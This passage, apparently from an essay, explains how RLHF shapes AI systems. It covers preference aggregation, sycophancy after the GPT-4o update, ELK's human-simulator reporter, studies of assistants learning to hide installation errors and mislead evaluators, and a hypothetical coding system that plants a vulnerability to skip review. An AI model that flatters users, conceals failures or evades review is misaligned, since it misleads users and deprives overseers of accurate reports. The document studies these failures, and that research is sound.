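In the 60–40 example, if the answer each person likes less is worth zero to her, always writing A gives an average utility of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and always writing B gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, a ratio of 1.33. The ratio depends on where zero is set. Making each answer worth 10 more units to everyone would change nobody's choices, but the ratio would fall to 12.4 / 11.8, or 1.05. Gölz and colleagues handle this by assuming all utilities lie between 0 and 1. They also assume each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with β setting how closely choices follow utility.

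If each person gives one rating, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. As an illustration, they suppose that people pick the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the formula gives 2.34, so even the best method can guarantee only about 43% of the achievable average.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. Suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the other 81% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. With β at 4.6, people choose the special answer over any other about half the time. The special answer's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is about 0.08, but the ratings don't show which answer is special. Linking several ratings to each person might reveal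 it, because the same people would keep choosing it. Even then, the limit applies to every method that gives little weight to an answer that loses all its head-to-head comparisons.

RLHF does worse than the best possible method. If training can move the system any distance from its starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the formula, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. In practice, developers keep the system close to its starting model, and its worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion in this analysis.

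Suppose 96% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the ratings compare A or B with C. With β at 4.6, B wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C and A wins 4.6%, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, and the system has to stay close to that model, training pushes the system towards B, even though B is worth 0.04 on average and A is worth 0.21. About 70% of people would choose A over B, but the developers collected too few ratings of that pair to correct the scores.

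Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 in their illustration, even when the system must stay close to its starting model. Instead of scoring each answer, this method looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival. It would still choose A in the 60–40 example, since most ratings favour A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the method's guarantee covers the average over the whole population and doesn't extend to groups within it.

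These results describe worst cases and don't show how much average utility any existing chatbot loses. The exponential bound depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. The conclusion about RLHF is also disputed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply to their work subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

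### One system for people who disagree

On the measurement view, a split between raters can reflect a real division in the population. In the 60–40 example, each rating is good evidence of what one person wants, and together the ratings could show that two groups want opposite things. A single score loses this information. Reward models also tend to be confident about pairs that raters disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's majority scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters had agreed which was better, and 1.22 points apart when they hadn't.

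On the report view, the pooled score may not describe anyone. It predicts what a randomly chosen person will click, but nobody has a gap of 0.29. Someone who holds this view can also reject the claim that pooling chose the wrong answer, because that claim depends on reading the 3 and the 6 as amounts of something people want, when they only summarize how reliably people choose. The distortion results therefore matter most to people who think that ratings measure wants and that wants can be compared between people.

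Developers can reply that they have to release some system, and it has to respond when a user asks about diabetes. A pooled score can be a reasonable compromise even if it matches nobody's preference, just as the best place for a street's only bus stop may not be outside anybody's house. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, argues that developers can't avoid deciding how to weigh people's preferences and can only choose whether to do so consciously.

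This is a good reply to the complaint that the score describes no one, but it doesn't justify any particular way of combining ratings. Developers who use the standard formula get something close to a Borda count whether or not they would have chosen one. And a compromise makes sense only if people want different things. If six raters missed a wrong blood-sugar figure, developers should correct it, and if the raters understood "helpful" differently, developers should rewrite the question.

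A single system also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. In the 60–40 example, always writing A gives people 1.8 units on average and always writing B gives them 2.4. A system that asks users which they want, and then writes it, gives them 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. Asking is better than always writing B as long as the interruption reduces the average user's benefit by less than 1.8 units. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often adopt rules such as asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but found that AI judges unfairly give lower scores to systems that do this, because the judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree.

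Asking the user works for a question about diabetes, where the answer mainly affects them. It doesn't help when people disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, because the answer also affects the neighbour, who isn't part of the conversation.

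## Whether trained systems aim at what people want or at what they will approve

Even when all of a system's users want the same thing from it, training on their ratings may not produce a system that aims at that thing. Developers usually intend a chatbot to give accurate and useful answers, but the reward model predicts which answers raters will pick. The trained system pursues whatever earned high scores in training, and this learned target could be accuracy, approval, or something that accompanied both, such as a confident tone.

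If raters favour confident answers, a well-fitted reward model will score confident answers highly, whatever its developers think the ratings measure.

### A hedged answer and a confident one

Suppose a chatbot can answer difficult medical questions in two styles. Its hedged answers are correct 80% of the time, and raters approve 70% of them. Its confident answers are correct only 60% of the time, but raters approve 85% of them. This could happen if, in every 100 confident answers, raters approve all 60 correct ones and 25 of the 40 wrong ones. In every 100 hedged answers, they would reject all 20 wrong ones and also 10 of the 80 correct ones because they sound too cautious.

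If developers train the chatbot to earn approval, it will learn the confident style. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of RLHF in which training reweights the answers the system would have given anyway:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(k × score)

The value of k sets how strongly training favours high scores over keeping the system close to its starting point. Suppose the chatbot starts by using each style half the time, the score is the approval rate, and k is 20. Training then raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 95%. Approval rises from 77.5% to 84.3%, while accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the chatbot had improved.

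Training on questions that raters can fully check does not favour a system that aims at correct answers over one that aims at approved answers. Careful raters approve an answer to such a question exactly when it is correct, so the two systems behave identically and get the same scores. They behave differently only on questions that raters can't check, and there the system that aims at approval gets higher ratings.

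### The missing diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out whichever plan looks best to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone.

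To predict what a tampered camera will show, the model must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

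Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the model represents about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In the training cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

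Mistakes in the training data give the human simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 2 cases in 100, a perfect human simulator matches all 100 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 98.

Better data helps less than one might expect. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the result herself. If she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, an observer who thinks only of other weaknesses will miss it. A reporter that copies the observer will miss it too, so its answer will not match her label. But a reporter could simulate an extremely thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match every label and still fail on a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

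Christiano and colleagues then imagine AI assistants that teach people more science so that they can label harder cases. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people. It would go wrong only when the vault's model had learned something that the people and their assistants hadn't. This could happen because training a network to make predictions may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than teaching them to anyone.

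This argument is about the worst case, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They also say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce. So they have shown that good performance on checkable questions doesn't guarantee truthful answers elsewhere, but not that training usually produces human simulators.

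They also chose a question with a factual answer, since whether the diamond is in the room doesn't depend on what anyone believes. With the goldfish poems, a direct translator would have to report which poem a reader wants, as distinct from the one she would sincerely say she wants, and the report view rejects that distinction.

### A system that can describe what people want

A system clever enough to fool its raters probably understands what they want, but its training may not make that its target. Dragan once worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards because it didn't understand that the owner cared about it. She no longer has that worry, because a current language model given a description of the scene will answer that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. Her concern now is that developers don't know how to make a system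 aim at what it knows people want. They train it on ratings, so its target comes from the ratings.

In her hypothetical example, a programming system earns good ratings when engineers deploy the code it writes, but reviewers miss some subtle faults. The reward model therefore learns to favour code that gets deployed, which is slightly different from code that does what people want. Later the engineers give the system more permissions and check less of its work. The most effective way to get a lot of code deployed may then be to plant a vulnerability that lets it skip review.

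Dragan thinks it is promising to ask the model what people want and train on its answers, but she doesn't think the answers are stable enough yet. One model answered yes when it was asked whether to make people falsely believe they were happy and told to reply only yes or no. When it was also asked for an explanation, it answered that this would be wrong.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

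The problem in the vault arises because the camera doesn't show everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what ordinary RLHF does when raters similarly see only part of what happened. ChatGPT users, for instance, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on.

In their model, a system acts and a sequence of events s takes place, which has a true value G(s) to the rater. She sees only a record of it, O(s), such as a log file. From the record she forms a belief about what might have happened, and she judges the episode by its average value under that belief:

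G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that might have occurred

B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives to s′ after seeing the record. When she compares two records, her choices follow the usual formula with G_obs in place of G. The developers assume that she saw everything and fit a reward model to her choices. If the same events always produce the same record, then with enough ratings they recover G_obs, apart from a constant. Training therefore maximizes the average of G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. J_obs measures how good the system's behaviour looks to the rater, while the average of G, called J, measures how good it is.

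Suppose an assistant is asked to install some software, and the attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error message −4, and doing nothing 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't find out. On average, an attempt with visible errors is worth 3 (half of 10 plus half of −4), and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 2.

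After a hidden failure, the log doesn't mention the software. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log conceals a failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, she values it at −0.6. An attempt with hidden errors then looks worth 4.7 on average (half of 10 plus half of −0.6), so training favours hiding them. If she thinks concealment is 90% likely, the same attempt looks worth only 2.3, and training favours leaving errors visible. The switch happens when she puts the chance of concealment at two-thirds. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar installation task, and the trained system began to hide errors exactly where their theory predicted.

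Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The trained system causes the rater to overestimate it more than she would the best possible system, so it looks better to her. The second failure, overjustification, happens when the system gives up too much of what the rater wants to avoid being underestimated. In their example, a successful installation normally prints no message, and a suspicious rater takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant therefore learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

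They prove that when ordinary RLHF ranks a worse system above the best one, the worse system must show at least one of these failures. For any system, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The worse system has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best system, so this difference is larger for the worse system. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The same result applies to direct preference optimization.

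Developers could instead take the rater's beliefs into account when they interpret her choices. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary RLHF had missed the best behaviour, and the method found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that case were compatible with several different sets of values. In that case, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so her ratings give only an average of the two outcomes. In the example with the long log, the ratings and the rater's beliefs together determine what she values.

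The method requires developers to know what raters believe about events they haven't seen, and these beliefs vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues also point out that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Small errors about a rater's beliefs lead to only small errors about her values, but this is guaranteed only when the ratings leave no ambiguity.

### The GPT-4o update

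In the best-known public case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

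The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, which the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

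Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was likely to miss the model's sycophancy because its measures included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

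OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI altered several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and published no figures for sycophancy before or after. The company wrote that it was its own responsibility "to interpret that feedback correctly", and did not blame users for rating wrongly.

### How a lean towards agreement grows

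Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. They consider users who reveal a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Suppose that the starting model agrees 20% of the time and that agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With k = 1 in the formula above, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and with k = 2 to 65%. If corrections score one point higher instead, training with k = 1 lowers the rate to 8%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, a one-point advantage for agreeing answers raises the rate to just 7%, even with k = 2.

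To test whether real reward scores are higher for agreement or correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each one, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others.

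On most prompts the reward models scored the truthful answer higher, and optimising harder against them made the answers more accurate. That share might differ for answers a chatbot writes without being told which side to take, because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree. A system that endorses a mistake on a third of such prompts would still be a poor adviser.

Raters might reward agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs buttons, but they haven't tested this. They describe sycophancy as "a feature of the preference distribution", and say that the reward model hasn't failed when it learns to favour agreement, since it has predicted the ratings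 correctly.

Agreement is harder to judge when someone asks for personal advice, because there may be no correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, each with a majority verdict that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

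In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and then an AI response that either did or didn't support the person who had asked. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either agreeable or less agreeable. In both, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality and trusted the sycophantic AI more. These responses also made them more certain that they (or the person in the story) were in the right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively.

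A reward model trained on those quality ratings would learn to favour the agreeable chatbot. It is less certain that this would go against what the users want. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts in the second experiment, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation, and didn't follow up to see whether they regretted their decisions.

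### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Tasks with known answers give a cleaner test. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They measured three things that people easily run together: whether an output was correct, whether human evaluators approved it, and how well it scored on the automatic reward used in training. (Theirs appears to be the experiment that Dragan described in her talk.)

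For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments for and against an answer and the other on visitors' preferences on Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. People who check programs tend to write simple tests like these, and the reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

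The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the programmers had ten for each program, and both earned more for correct judgments. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose in all three cases, and evaluators accepted far more of the wrong outputs.

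| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and tested them a little more. A few gullible people can't account for it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs.

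After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and was less likely to contradict itself while defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set for that problem. The original model's program passed 58%, and its fault was easier to spot.

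When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the evaluators had little time, and the models were small and dated from 2023. More time or expertise might have narrowed the gap.

The experiment also gives some evidence about what the model learned to aim at. The programs fooled people whose tests had played no part in training, so the model had learned something more general than how to pass two particular tests. We might describe it as a tendency to write whatever gets past a casual check. But the same behaviour fits other descriptions, just as a person's choices fit many accounts of what she wants, and the results can be explained without assuming that the model represented its evaluators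 or set out to deceive them.

### Ratings given after the outcome is known

People often find out later whether an answer was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the value someone expects at the end of a conversation (foresight) with the value she reports once she knows how things turned out (hindsight). An assistant can raise her expectations by making the options sound better than they are, but that doesn't make the option she chooses any better.

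The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the products' features. Researchers can't easily make thousands of raters buy televisions and wait, so a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome, and the rater gives feedback after seeing that outcome. The simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence about the products, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation contains errors.

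Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, with a larger language model playing both customer and rater for each. They recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Each person rated the assistant before learning whether the product met the requirement and again afterward, and buyers could return the product. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

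| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants scored almost the same on the first rating but differed by more than a point on the second. A developer who chose by the first rating would have picked the assistant that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

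The results support asking for ratings in hindsight when a decision's outcome soon becomes clear. They are weaker evidence of how real raters would shape a system, because people took part only in the final test, and the experimenters had told them what to shop for. Hindsight also doesn't help when the outcome hides the problem from the rater, so the diner with the stolen table would give the same thumbs-up after her dinner.

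### Whether the report view can call this a fault

The measurement view easily explains what went wrong with the first shopping assistant. The customers wanted a suitable television, but their early ratings overstated how well the assistant had served them, and training optimized for those ratings. The report view seems unable to explain the failure this way, because on that view there is no want underlying a rating that the assistant could have failed to satisfy.

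Someone who holds the report view can reply that they deny only a further fact about what people want, not facts about televisions, programs or diamonds. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators whether a program was correct, and many of the programs they approved were incorrect, whatever anyone said. The confident medical answers are faulty in the same way. But this reply doesn't explain why a developer should care more about correctness than about approval, unless people want correct answers.

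The best answer is that people say so, and that reports made later, or with more information, are still reports. The shoppers withdrew much of their approval when they learned what they had bought. On the report view, the first assistant is faulty because it wins approval that people take back once they know more. This complaint compares one set of responses with another, without reference to any hidden quantity. The later response counts for more, as it does when a diner learns that her table was stolen, so the practical advice is to ask people later and give them more information.

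This answer covers the shopping assistant, and it fits OpenAI's decision to withdraw an update that users had liked in a short trial. It is harder to defend when there is no later report, as with a diner who never finds out about the hacking. A defender of the report view can point to what she would say if someone told her, and could test that prediction by telling other diners in her position. But that is very close to claiming that ratings can be wrong about what an informed person would want. The two sides would train the same system, and would disagree only about whether her hypothetical answer reveals a want or is one more response.

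A system that also changes people's later reports is a harder case. Dragan imagines a chatbot that can't get a table at the restaurant a user asked for, and talks her into wanting to eat somewhere else. She gets a table there and gives a thumbs-up, and she may be just as pleased the next day, knowing all the facts. Similarly, someone whose chatbot assured him that he had no reason to apologise to a friend might say a year later that he was right not to. A proponent of the report view can point out that he would have said something different after talking to a less agreeable chatbot, but can't say which answer to train on. On the measurement view, one of the answers may be wrong about what he wanted, but showing which would require evidence from before the conversation.

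Using later reports also doesn't stop training from rewarding appearances. If developers train the vault's system on what people say after a year, a fake diamond that fools everyone for a year earns the full reward. People who hold either view can call that system faulty, because the diamond is gone. But if the system were meant to protect the owner's own satisfaction, someone who holds the report view would have no fact apart from the owner's reports to show that it had failed.

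## How ratings are collected and used under each view

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, how to check their answers and how to combine them. Suppose a user asks what a rapper sings in a chorus that contains a slur. Answer A prints the chorus in full, and answer B replaces the slur with asterisks. If seven in ten raters choose B, the developer still needs a reason to follow them, and the right choice of raters and questions depends on that reason.

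### Three reasons to follow a rating

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play. In the first, extension, they stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge thousands of cases themselves. A rater should choose the version of the chorus that she thinks the designers would choose. If they later disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her choice, since she was trying to reproduce their judgment.

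A rating used as evidence can give the designers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether answer A quotes the chorus accurately, or about a community's views, such as whether most listeners would object to seeing the slur in print. A rater can help with questions about a community's views because she is a good judge of other people's opinions or because she belongs to a representative sample.

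In the authority role, the raters' choice binds the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". He doesn't think a lone paid rater has this authority. A group can have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by the group's choices. One objection is that the company pays the raters and writes the questions. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance from them, though he accepts that AI companies seldom explicitly agree to be bound.

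Each role has different implications for the four decisions.

| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designers' own labels, or agreement between raters | One verdict per item |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters | Usually one verdict per item |
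| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of its opinions | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither of these | The share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither of these | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne's roles don't correspond neatly to the measurement view and the report view, because they concern why a developer should act on a rating, while the two views disagree about whether the rating is evidence of what the rater wants. Under extension, a rating is a fallible measurement of the designers' judgment, so a rater who hates censorship should still choose B if the company would. Evidence about a community is useful on either view. If ratings measure what people want, a developer can use a representative sample to estimate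 it. If ratings only record responses, the developer can still use the sample to forecast how many people will object.

The authority role is closest to the idea that a rating is a decision about how the system should behave, which is one form of the report view. But a person can believe that raters have real, measurable wants and still think their ratings should be binding, just as most people believe that voters have real wants and that election results should be binding.

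A user who gives answer B a thumbs-down because she wanted the actual words doesn't quite fit any of the roles. Her rating is evidence about what one person wants, since she isn't standing in for the designers or representing anyone else. This is the kind of case the measurement view handles best, but Coyne's scheme covers it only if a community can have one member.

### Whom to ask

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors after a screening test. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on which answer was better, and about as often on which passages were sensitive. They also scored candidates' replies to sensitive prompts, with a target of 6 out of 7. All three targets were flexible, and the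 final selection was subjective.

Coyne quotes the researchers as saying that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, which is the second of four influences they list. The first is the contractors' preferences, and the other two concern OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts and were drawn from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The contractors also had to work out what the writer of each prompt had intended, so their ratings are evidence about what that writer wanted. InstructGPT is therefore a less pure case of extension than Coyne's quotation suggests.

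OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without any screening. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If screening had selected people who shared the researchers' standard, the screened group should have agreed more. (The two groups may have judged different material, so this isn't proof that the screening failed.)

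Anthropic selected raters differently that year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and looked closely at the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept working with those who had the most sophisticated and varied conversations with the chatbot, guessing that these workers would also judge its answers better. They didn't filter raters by agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

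Coyne classifies this as the evidence role because Anthropic chose people for the quality of their thinking and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". That is reasonable, but Bai and colleagues give a more modest reason for leaving the terms open. They wanted to test a training method, not establish what helpfulness is.

Neither company had a sample that could represent a population. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. This doesn't matter if contractors only extend OpenAI's judgment, but they couldn't serve as a poll or a legislature. Screening raters for agreement with the designers would also distort a poll. Suppose that 60% of listeners want the slur hidden, as the designers do. If screening starts with a representative group of 100 and removes half of those who would print the slur, 60 raters who would hide it and 20 who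 would print it remain. A community split 60–40 then appears to be split 75–25.

### What to ask

The same raters can give opposite ratings if the developer changes the instructions. When OpenAI collected ratings for training, it told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers say they really cared about. An answer that gives a user the dangerous details he asked for should often win under the first instruction and lose under the second.

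Raters can also follow an instruction faithfully and produce a result the model's designers don't want. OpenAI asked contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues considered such hedging a flaw and suspect that it arose partly because raters followed this instruction.

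Anthropic collected ratings of helpfulness and harm separately. In one task, raters asked the chatbot for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of rating did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Models trained on both could learn to help in some conversations and refuse in others.

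Telling raters what their answers are for may change those answers too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a system adjusted their choices, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they approved of. On the measurement view, this is a distortion the developer should try to remove, but if a rating is a decision about how the system should behave, raters who adjust their choices this way are doing their job properly.

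### Training raters to fit the formula

The same paper tests whether developers can get people to choose in the way that a training formula assumes. The main candidates for how people choose are again by partial return (the sum of the rewards in a clip) and by regret (how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible). The researchers taught people a game in which a van loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Everyone playing the same game learned the same point values, and the researchers varied only how they prepared people or asked for their choices.

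In the simplest experiment, three groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to steer people towards partial return. The third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to steer them towards regret.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret | Reward learned from the choices |
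|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Better for both |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No | Better for both |
| Changed the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly | Better for both |

A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to steer them towards a third formula, based on how much a route changes the total a player can expect. They misjudged how people would take the question, which moved the group significantly towards the regret formula instead.

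Most of these groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, although each person made as many as 50. One or two unusual people could therefore have had a large effect on the results for a group of nine. The experiments also provide little evidence about ordinary chatbot ratings, because the formulas make the same predictions when raters judge a single reply. The researchers expect the method to matter more for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

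Supporters can describe all this as calibrating an instrument. A nurse asks a patient to sit quietly for a few minutes before she takes his blood pressure, and the reading is still a real measurement. In the van game, the quantity to be measured is the points people were taught. The reward learned from people's choices led to near-perfect play more often in eight of the ten comparisons with a control group, including two from the tunnel experiment. That is better evidence than a closer fit to the formula, because people who just followed instructions would also fit it more closely.

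Critics can reply that the method makes the data fit the model. Their best evidence is the one comparison in which the reward learned from people's choices clearly led to worse play. These people had learned to calculate partial return, and they followed that formula more closely. The researchers attribute the worse play to a weakness of the formula, which can't distinguish between some rewards that call for different behaviour. Raters can therefore follow a model more closely while their ratings become less useful for finding out what they were told to value.

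The calibration argument works in the game because the researchers set the points and could hold them fixed. Nobody has told a rater what each version of the chorus is worth to her. A lesson on how to weigh offence against accuracy might help her express a view she already holds, or it might give her a new one, and her ratings would look the same either way. On the report view, there is nothing to calibrate in such a case. The rater has responded to a new question, and the developer has to say why her new response is a better guide than the old one.

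### How to check the answers

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. Wu later asked 50 other people to judge pairs from the same collection, and they agreed with its recorded labels 56.1% of the time.

If Anthropic's raters were supposed to extend the researchers' judgment, 63% agreement is a bad result. If they were providing evidence about facts, somebody was often wrong, but we can't tell who from the percentage alone. The raters were wrong in at least some cases, because they often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. If they were representing a community, 63% may accurately reflect how divided that community is. If they had authority, the researchers' opinion of each answer wouldn't matter.

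Coyne therefore warns developers not to use agreement as a check when they want to know a community's views or give raters authority. He says less about what to use instead, but some checks don't depend on good raters agreeing with each other. A developer can compare the sample's make-up with the population's, see whether a second sample gives similar totals, and look for people who contradict themselves on repeated items.

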